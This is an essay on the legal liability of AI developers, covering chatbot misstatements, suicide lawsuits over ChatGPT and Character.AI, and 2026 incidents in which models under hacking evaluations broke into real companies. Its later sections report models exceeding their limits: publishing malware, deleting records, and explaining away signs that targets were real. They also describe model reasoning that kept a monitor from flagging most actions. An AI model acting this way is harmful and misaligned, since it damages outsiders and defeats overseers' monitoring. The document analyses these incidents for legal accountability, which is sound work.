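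The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He said he had told Meta about the falsehood months earlier and that the chatbot had repeated it. They settled that August, and in October he sued Google over other false accusations. A complaint like the one he made to Meta alerts a developer to a particular false statement. Walters lost because OpenAI knew only in general that its chatbot made false statements, and he had never asked it for a correction. It may be difficult to stop a model from ever repeating a claim in different words, but a developer can at least filter answers about the person who complained.

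The deployer of a chatbot can be in a weaker position than its developer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, which Moffatt did not read. The airline refused the refund.

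In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. A seller has to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* reports that Air Canada had suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The airline also relied on the terms of its contract but never produced them. The tribunal did not expect a customer to check one part of a website against another, and it awarded about C$650, according to Business Law Today.

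The customer did not have to prove how often Air Canada's chatbot was wrong or that the airline knew about its errors. The airline could have checked the answer against its own fare rules, whereas OpenAI had no list of true facts about every radio host. The customer also had good reason to trust an airline about its own fares. The decision does not bind other courts, and a prominent warning might have changed the result. But a company that invites customers to ask its chatbot about refunds would find it awkward to argue that customers were foolish to believe the answers.

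False advice can also kill. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the allegations are true, she believed the output and died as a result, so most of the reasoning in *Walters* would not apply.

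### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

The first prominent case about a death concerned Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of such conversations. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The defendants argued that the chatbot was a service and that its output was free speech.

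*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports that Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, adds that the judge found sufficient allegations that Google had actual knowledge of the dangers and gave significant help.

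At that stage, Conway was assuming that Garcia's allegations were true. Walters had survived the same stage but lost sixteen months later, when he needed evidence. Garcia's family settled through mediation before her case got that far, according to WTKS's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). No jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

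Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that dozens of state attorneys general told the court the company had marketed its service as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to "Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction" (Character.AI, December 2026). People with unpaid injury claims generally share what remains after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. If $10 million remained for $200 million of claims, each claimant would get five cents on the dollar, however good the evidence of what the company knew.

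Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to a summary of their complaint by the law firm Anderson Kill, they allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him technical information about methods, that this was foreseeable, and that the lack of effective safeguards was a design defect.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve such cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Schulman can now decide the questions the cases share, but each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative.

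The main shared question is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI says it is a service, which would rule out strict product liability and leave the families to prove carelessness. Courts have typically seen software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Conway's ruling supports the families, but it does not bind a California judge. Her distinction is also harder to apply to *Raine*, because a reply that validates suicidal thoughts is both a result of the design and a string of words, while a missing age check is clearly part of a design.

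State governments are using a different legal theory. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. The attorneys general mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety, but also that it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". The second allegation is difficult for OpenAI because it beat Walters by showing how often it had told users that ChatGPT was unreliable. A company can give both messages, but a court that credits the disclaimer will presumably want to know which one most users noticed.

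### What OpenAI's published rates measure

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published figures on how many users show signs of crisis and how well its model responds. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and HODL FM's *OpenAI Strengthens ChatGPT's Mental Health Safeguards* calculates that this is roughly 1.2 million people a week. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

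OpenAI also tested its model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It wanted the model to respond safely, for example by directing the user to a crisis line. In automated grading, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the version released in August. The failure rate fell by about three-fifths, from 23% to 9%.

The 9% and 23% error rates can't simply be multiplied by 1.2 million to give 108,000 and 276,000 people a week, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to make the model fail. It says the rates don't represent average use. For real conversations, it published only an estimated 65% fall in the rate of replies that didn't fully meet its standard. Without the starting rate, nobody outside the company can say how many people received such replies. The table shows three possibilities, assuming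 that each of the 1.2 million receives one reply that matters.

| Assumed failure rate before the update | People failed each week before | People failed each week after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 420 |
| 1% | 12,000 | 4,200 |
| 10% | 120,000 | 42,000 |

Even the lowest row describes more than 20,000 people a year after the update.

People in crisis also tend to exchange many messages. If 1% of replies fell short and failures were independent, a user who received 50 replies would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one bad one. At a failure rate of 0.35%, the chance would be 16%. Failures are probably not independent, though. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that the company's safeguards could break down in long conversations. OpenAI later reported over 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations.

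These figures don't show what happened in any particular conversation. A model could score 91% if it handled every direct plea for help well but failed whenever a user presented the subject as philosophy or fiction. The standard is also uncertain, because the clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. And whether a reply met the standard doesn't establish whether it helped or hurt the user.

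The families have the transcripts, which are much better evidence of what ChatGPT told a particular boy than its average failure rate is. If it encouraged him to die, the fact that it would have replied properly to 91 of 100 other people doesn't excuse that, and if it repeatedly urged him to get help, the failure rate doesn't make those replies worse.

### What a company learns from one user's messages

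The dates of the deaths affect what the published figures can prove. Adam Raine died six months before OpenAI released them, so his parents need older internal records to show what the company knew. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, six months after the release. According to his father's lawsuit, Mathias asked ChatGPT that March whether he should kill himself. By then OpenAI had publicly estimated how many users were in danger and acknowledged that its model sometimes failed them.

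This is still the kind of general knowledge that did not help Walters, but it may count for more here because the legal test is different. Defamation law concerns the publisher's fault over a particular statement, partly to protect free speech, while ordinary negligence usually requires only general foreseeability. The size of the harm also matters, since under Learned Hand's formula a death justifies far more expensive precautions than a false summary that one journalist did not believe.

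The families also say OpenAI had information about the individual users. According to the Raines' complaint, the company's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. OpenAI could reply that no employee read them. That would not matter much under a "had reason to know" standard, as with the test report the benefits official didn't read. If the rule required actual knowledge, it would be harder to say whether a company knows what only its software has recorded.

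OpenAI could also reply that most flags are wrong, because so few users are in danger. Suppose its software catches 90% of the 1.2 million users in danger and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1.08 million people correctly and about 8 million wrongly, so a single flag would be right only 12% of the time. But if the errors were independent, a user flagged twice would have about a 92% chance of being in danger. The errors aren't fully independent, because a novelist writing about suicide might set off the software every day. Still, hundreds of flags over several months are much stronger evidence than one.

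How accurate a flag has to be also depends on what the company does with it. Michigan's unemployment agency took people's money based on flags that were mostly wrong. Showing a crisis line to a novelist does almost no harm, so a developer can reasonably do that at 12% accuracy. Calling the police to someone's home would be intolerable with 8 million wrong flags. Between the two, a developer could end the conversation, switch to a more cautious model or have a person read the exchange. In a 2026 update, OpenAI described short safety summaries that help its models recognise danger building up over time. In its internal tests, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without them in everyday chats, which suggests the precaution has little effect on ordinary users' experience.

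California's rules of evidence generally prevent claimants from using later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. But the state's Supreme Court has allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a product, the families may be able to use its later safety improvements as evidence, and may also have an easier test to meet.

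In another case, a woman sued OpenAI after the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that the company encouraged the gunman through ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from each other. One exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient had told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the victim.

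A chatbot company is not a therapist, and it has hundreds of millions of users rather than a few dozen patients. But the plaintiffs allege that the replies OpenAI's model wrote contributed to the harm, not only that the company failed to intervene. Under that theory, they can rely on the ordinary duty not to make things worse, without establishing a special duty to rescue.

### Whether a better reply would have saved a life

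Causation may be the hardest thing for the families to prove. Courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. They make exceptions, for instance where a hospital was responsible for the patient's safety or where the wrong caused the mental illness. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines, OpenAI said that Adam had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of OpenAI's terms of use.

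The last point resembles Tesla's complaint about George McGee and is weak for the same reason, since teenagers ignoring terms of use is no more surprising than drivers reaching for their phones. The 100 referrals are more important. They may show either that the safeguards worked and he would have died anyway, or that ChatGPT detected the danger a hundred times and continued the conversation.

The families have to show that proper care would probably have prevented the death, meaning a probability above 50%. OpenAI's own figures can support part of this argument. If a safer model would have avoided 65% of bad replies, it would probably have avoided the one in question. But the person might have died even with a good reply. If a good reply would have saved 60% of people in that position, the chance that the safer model would have saved this one is 65% of 60%, or 39%, and the claim fails. A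 transcript can raise both numbers well above the average. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that one woman confided in ChatGPT in the hours before her death, and messages from such a night may show how she reacted to each reply.

The defence based on warnings is also weaker here than in *Walters*. Riehl, a journalist warned that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", could protect himself from a false summary by checking it, and he did. The same warning gives a suicidal 15-year-old no comparable way to protect himself, and the danger in these cases is often encouragement rather than a wrong fact. Many American courts also do not accept a warning as a substitute for a reasonably available safer design. The disclaimer would be more relevant in the epilepsy case, since a doctor could have checked the schedule, but the judge would have to decide whether a general notice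 about mistakes is enough when the chatbot has just produced detailed medical instructions.

If flags in a company's files can prove notice, a developer might stop scanning conversations, and it could credibly cite privacy as the reason. But in a negligence case, a company that has publicly estimated that over a million of its users each week may be planning suicide would struggle to argue that a careful developer would not scan them.

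## AI models that broke into outside systems, and the laws on developer liability

The families suing OpenAI lost relatives who had been using its chatbot. In 2026, while several AI developers were testing what their models could do, the models broke into the computers of companies that were not using the models and had accepted no terms or warnings. These incidents show how the law treats outsiders, and Anthropic, at least, has documented them unusually well.

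### What the models did

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, during an evaluation. Anthropic started checking its own tests two days later (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). On 30 July it reported that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Two of the three had not noticed the intrusions (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

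Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four, Anthropic was running hacking exercises built by an outside company. Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic wrote in the instructions that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's public products, which is normal for such tests.

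In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after it failed to abort its task.

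In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had come to think that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original test with clearer signs that the target was real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

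The new explanation could increase Anthropic's legal exposure, because a model that tends to explain away warning signs could do so wherever customers use it, while a wrongly connected network endangers outsiders only until someone disconnects it. Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use.

Other developers have had similar incidents. A Meta model entered another company's systems, according to "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing" (CNN, August 2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, according to "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI" (The Indian Express, September 2026).

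### Notice before and after July 2026

As in the ChatGPT cases, notice depends on what the developer knew or should have known before the victim's loss.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who had notice |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Nobody, until Anthropic found the record in August |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's first report | Nobody at Anthropic, until its review in July |
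| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | All developers |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents | All developers |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online, in a test where it was meant to have internet access | All developers |
| August and September | Meta and Google confirm incidents, and Anthropic reports a fourth | All developers |

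The record of the January incident sat in Anthropic's files for about seven months, like the unread test report at the benefits agency, but Anthropic had many more records to search. It eventually used software to search 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant. A claimant could argue that a careful developer would have run such searches routinely. Anthropic could answer that it had no particular reason to look before OpenAI's disclosure, and that its first search missed the January incident anyway.

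The first victims may not need to prove that the developer had notice of an earlier break-in. An army that opens a firing range should check the backstop before anyone has shot a passer-by. Likewise, a developer that switches off a model's safeguards, tells it to hack something and connects the exercise to the internet should expect that the model could break into outside systems.

Later victims could easily establish foreseeability. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in about 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000. If Anthropic repeated those runs under the same conditions, and incidents were independent, the chance of at least one more would be about 95%. No one could predict which company a model would attack next, but negligence law usually requires only general foreseeability.

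Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, compares a developer to an employer who supervises staff badly. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), an investment bank's employee had defrauded an outsider. New York's highest court allowed a claim against the bank because the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that there was a special risk of fraud. A model with several break-ins on record looks much like that employee, and the developer both made and deployed the model.

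### What a hacked company would have to prove

In a negligence claim against Anthropic, the open internet connection would be the easiest breach to prove. Isolating a test costs little compared with the damage a hacking model can do, so the Learned Hand formula favours the victim. TechSpot quotes Anthropic as admitting a "failure of operational security". Anthropic also wrote that it believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended, which comes close to conceding causation. Anthropic might still argue that the outside company that built the exercises was more to blame.

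A claim about missing supervision would also be fairly strong. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found that the live monitors it has since built reliably catch this behaviour, and that the hacking filter on one of its public models would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic doesn't use that filter in hacking tests because the filter would flag too much legitimate activity, but a monitor that looked for activity outside the exercise would have flagged less of it.

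Some monitors would not have helped. Anthropic tested one that reviews records afterwards, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A victim whose only complaint was that Anthropic had failed to use this monitor might therefore fail to prove causation.

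It would be much harder to prove that Anthropic trained the model carelessly. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, so a victim would struggle to name the training step that a careful developer would have changed. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that developers should be liable without fault because of problems like this. In Weil's view, negligence law can't deal with behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, since no reasonable precaution was available.

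Ramakrishnan replies that running or releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. Courts also require less proof of causation when the breach is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, this can be enough to infer that the negligence caused it. These points answer Weil better when a model has already broken into several companies than when nobody could have expected its first failure.

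Courts could impose liability without fault on their own, but the law professor Ryan Calo said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that they are unlikely to if they see AI as socially useful. Another law professor, Anat Lior, pointed out that courts don't always need to understand a model's inner workings. If a driverless car runs a red light, a judge can infer fault from that alone.

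The victim's greatest difficulty may be that courts are cautious about negligence claims for purely financial loss. Suppose a model reads a company's database without changing anything, and the company spends $300,000 on investigators and new passwords. Ramakrishnan cites a 2003 California ruling, *Intel v. Hamidi*, to argue that tort law gives no remedy for such an intrusion. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted would have a better case, although courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

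American computer crime law lets some hacking victims sue, but they generally have to show that the defendant intentionally entered their system without permission. A developer that thought its model was in a sealed exercise did not intend to enter an outside system, and current law does not treat the model as a person whose intention could count instead.

Ramakrishnan would fill this gap with a new duty. Developers would have to take care not to create or release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. One argument for the duty is that many developers have already promised governments to guard against such behaviour. Limiting the duty to serious wrongs is sensible, because a general duty to avoid causing financial loss would make developers liable to almost any business that a model disrupted.

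The victim's poor security could also reduce the award. According to Chan, Anthropic said Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. If a jury assigned 20% of the fault to a company for its weak password, the company would recover $240,000 of a $300,000 loss.

### California's two statutes

Two relevant California laws took effect on 1 January 2026. One of them, AB 316, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Anthropic therefore could not defeat a claim under California law by arguing that Claude chose its own target. It could still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

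AB 316 therefore changes less than it may appear to. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour by saying that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions, and AB 316 does not affect that defence. The law is more useful against a company that deploys someone else's model and argues that the model is a separate actor, much as Air Canada did with its chatbot.

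The other law, SB 53, applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but a hacked company can't sue under these provisions.

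The 2026 incidents probably fall outside SB 53's duty to report. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which describes the break-ins well, but only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Other reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the break-ins, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done.

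A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 without telling a company that the developer's model had broken into its systems, although data breach laws might require the developer to do so. A published framework may still help a victim in court. If a developer promised in its framework to isolate its hacking tests and did not, the promise would be good evidence of what the developer considered reasonable care.

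Congress could override some of this. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, which would suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. That description fits SB 53 better than AB 316, which concerns defences in ordinary lawsuits.

### The European Union's product liability directive

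EU Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly covers software, including AI. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. An update that substantially changes an older model may bring it under the new rules. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

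The directive would not have helped the organisations that the models attacked. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used only for professional purposes don't count. A privacy breach or a purely financial loss isn't enough on its own. A research model used only in its developer's tests has also arguably never reached the market, and Ramakrishnan notes the same gap in American product liability law.

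But the directive could work well for a private person. Suppose a company launches an AI agent in Europe in January 2027. While booking a holiday for its user, the agent enters a stranger's storage account and deletes her family photographs. The stranger would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

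The claimant doesn't have the agent's records, but a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once she has shown that her claim is plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It presumes that the agent was defective if the developer doesn't comply, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Entering a stranger's account while booking a holiday could well count as an obvious malfunction.

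If the technology is so complex that she would still face excessive difficulty, she only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. If her claim succeeds, she could recover her material losses, such as the cost of restoring the files, but compensation for distress depends on national law.

The developer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. EU countries can exclude this defence in some circumstances. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the developer itself knew, so leaving a model untested does not help the developer. Anthropic's September assessment has made the defence harder for all developers to use, because it describes in detail how a model can mistake real systems for simulated ones.

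### Proposals in Congress

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, comes closest to the facts of the 2026 incidents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The draft has one Republican sponsor. Most of its rules would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027.

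In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan also proposed a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The word "unintended" would need to be defined. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The user wanted a place but presumably didn't intend the hacking, and the developer didn't intend any of it. If such actions count as unintended, the developer may have to pay even when the user's instruction was careless. Courts would then have to decide how much the developer could recover from the user or the company that deployed the agent.

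The table shows the position on 5 December 2026.

| Law | Status | What the victim must prove | Could a hacked company use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | In force | Lack of care, causation and a kind of loss that the law covers | Yes, but financial loss alone is often not enough |
| AB 316 | In force | Nothing extra, as it only removes a defence | Yes, in a claim under California law |
| SB 53 | In force | Victims can't sue for breach of its safety rules | Only as evidence |
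| EU directive | For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Defect, damage and causation, but no fault | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Probably an unintended action by the model, and the harm it caused | Probably, if Congress passes it |

### System cards, risk reports and outside reviews

Developers publish evidence about their own models in system cards, which report a new model's test results, and in risk reports, which assess how likely a company's models are to cause serious harm. Under the American rules of evidence, a victim can use a company's own statements against it. An outside reviewer's findings are hearsay if the victim offers them to prove that they are true, but the victim can still use them as evidence of notice, meaning that the company had been warned.

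A system card helps a victim more when it is specific. Anthropic writes that earlier cards had described milder forms of the behaviour in the break-ins, such as Claude Mythos Preview recklessly searching for users' credentials. A victim could argue that these cards gave Anthropic notice of the general tendency. Anthropic could reply that its audits before release gave no warning of anything so severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no permitted solution. It has now added such a test, and a developer that doesn't do the same will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the next incident.

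The September assessment also contains error rates that later victims are likely to quote. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These figures don't show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because the test software was designed to provoke them. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. Even so, Anthropic could hardly claim to be unaware that its newer models might do this.

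The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low ("Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report", METR, October 2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

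Both sides could use this review in a lawsuit over a later break-in. The victim could argue that Anthropic had known since October that an expert doubted its monitoring. Anthropic could respond that the same expert agreed with its conclusion, and that the review concerned catastrophes, not stolen customer data. The company's response to the review would probably matter more. If it improved the monitoring within weeks, the review would help show that it took care. If it changed nothing and a model's break-in then went unnoticed for 30 hours, the review could support a claim for punitive damages.

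METR based part of its opinion on examples that the public version leaves out. A victim's lawyers would ask the court to order the examples disclosed. According to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general have already asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

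### Whether liability discourages testing

All this evidence exists because developers tested their models and kept or published the results. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason to test less and to keep or publish fewer results. Test results can be evidence that a model causes harm and that the company knew it, and that knowledge makes punitive damages more likely. Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive, but regulators often require them to test anyway.

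An invented example shows when the incentive not to test is strongest. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw with a 10% chance of causing a $50 million loss. If the developer never tests for it, the victim has a 40% chance of proving the claim, so the developer's expected cost is $2 million. If the developer finds the flaw and leaves it, the victim's chance rises to 90% and a jury adds $100 million in punitive damages, for an expected cost of $13.5 million. Fixing the flaw costs $3 million and prevents an expected loss of $5 million, but the developer spends least by never testing. If the fix cost only $1 million, testing and fixing would be cheapest.

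Liability is therefore most likely to discourage tests for flaws that are expensive to fix. Biased reasoning may be one such flaw, since Anthropic doesn't fully understand its cause.

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known that it was inducing patent infringement. A developer that cancelled a test after its engineers' warnings would be in much the same position as a commander who cancels one for fear of the result. The doctrine doesn't cover a developer that never considered the problem.

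Negligence law does cover that developer. Once other companies' incidents are public, failing to test for the same problem can be a breach in itself. If this raised the victim's chance of winning in the example from 40% to 70%, the developer's expected cost would be $3.5 million, and the $3 million fix would become the cheaper choice. But the victim would still have to prove what the missing test would have found.

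Developers also have some protection when they fix a flaw. Federal Rule of Evidence 407, much like California's rule, bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, but the federal rule also covers strict liability claims. A company hacked in April 2026 therefore could not use Anthropic's new monitors to prove that the old arrangements were careless, though it could mention them if Anthropic claimed that better monitoring had been impossible.

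The federal rule has two limits. It protects the repair, but many courts admit the investigation that led to it, so a judge might well let a jury read the September assessment. It also applies only to measures taken after the claimant's injury, so a company that a model attacked in November 2026 could use as evidence everything Anthropic had learned and changed by then. That seems fair to the new victim, but it means each published investigation helps later claimants.

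Strict liability, which does not require fault, would remove the need to prove what the developer knew. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted a model state law that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without proof of a defect. A developer could not reduce its liability under such a law by staying ignorant, and would have a good reason to find flaws before they caused harm it had to pay for.

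Ramakrishnan thinks this solves only part of the problem. Evidence of what the developer knew could still lead to punitive damages, and the victim would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. A company that releases its model for anyone to download, for instance, keeps no record of how people use it, so victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show which model the attacker used. A jury can hold that choice against the developer under negligence law, but strict liability gives the developer no such reason to choose the safer form of release.

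He also points out that strict liability can fail when the harm is larger than the developer's assets. Suppose a developer worth $900 billion can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, but one disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage and the other $5 trillion. Either would bankrupt the company, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Negligence law gives it some reason, because a jury might excuse a developer that had taken care.

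Legislatures could instead penalize developers for failing to find and report incidents. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against a developer that harms someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not employed independent investigators. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) discusses the opposite approach, which would give developers immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Immunity might produce more information, but a hacked company would bear its own loss even if the audit showed that the developer had been careless.

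The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. Anthropic searched its records and published the results even though two of the victims had noticed nothing, so the threat of lawsuits did not stop it. But it began the search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and a company in financial trouble might have made a different choice.

Ramakrishnan concludes that governments should require developers to investigate risks and have independent parties check their work. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A testing requirement would address the incentive problem more directly than any change to liability, because developers could no longer choose not to investigate risks.

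It would also lead to more exercises like the ones that went wrong, so it would need rules for running them safely. Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing before release, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), but would leave incident reporting voluntary.
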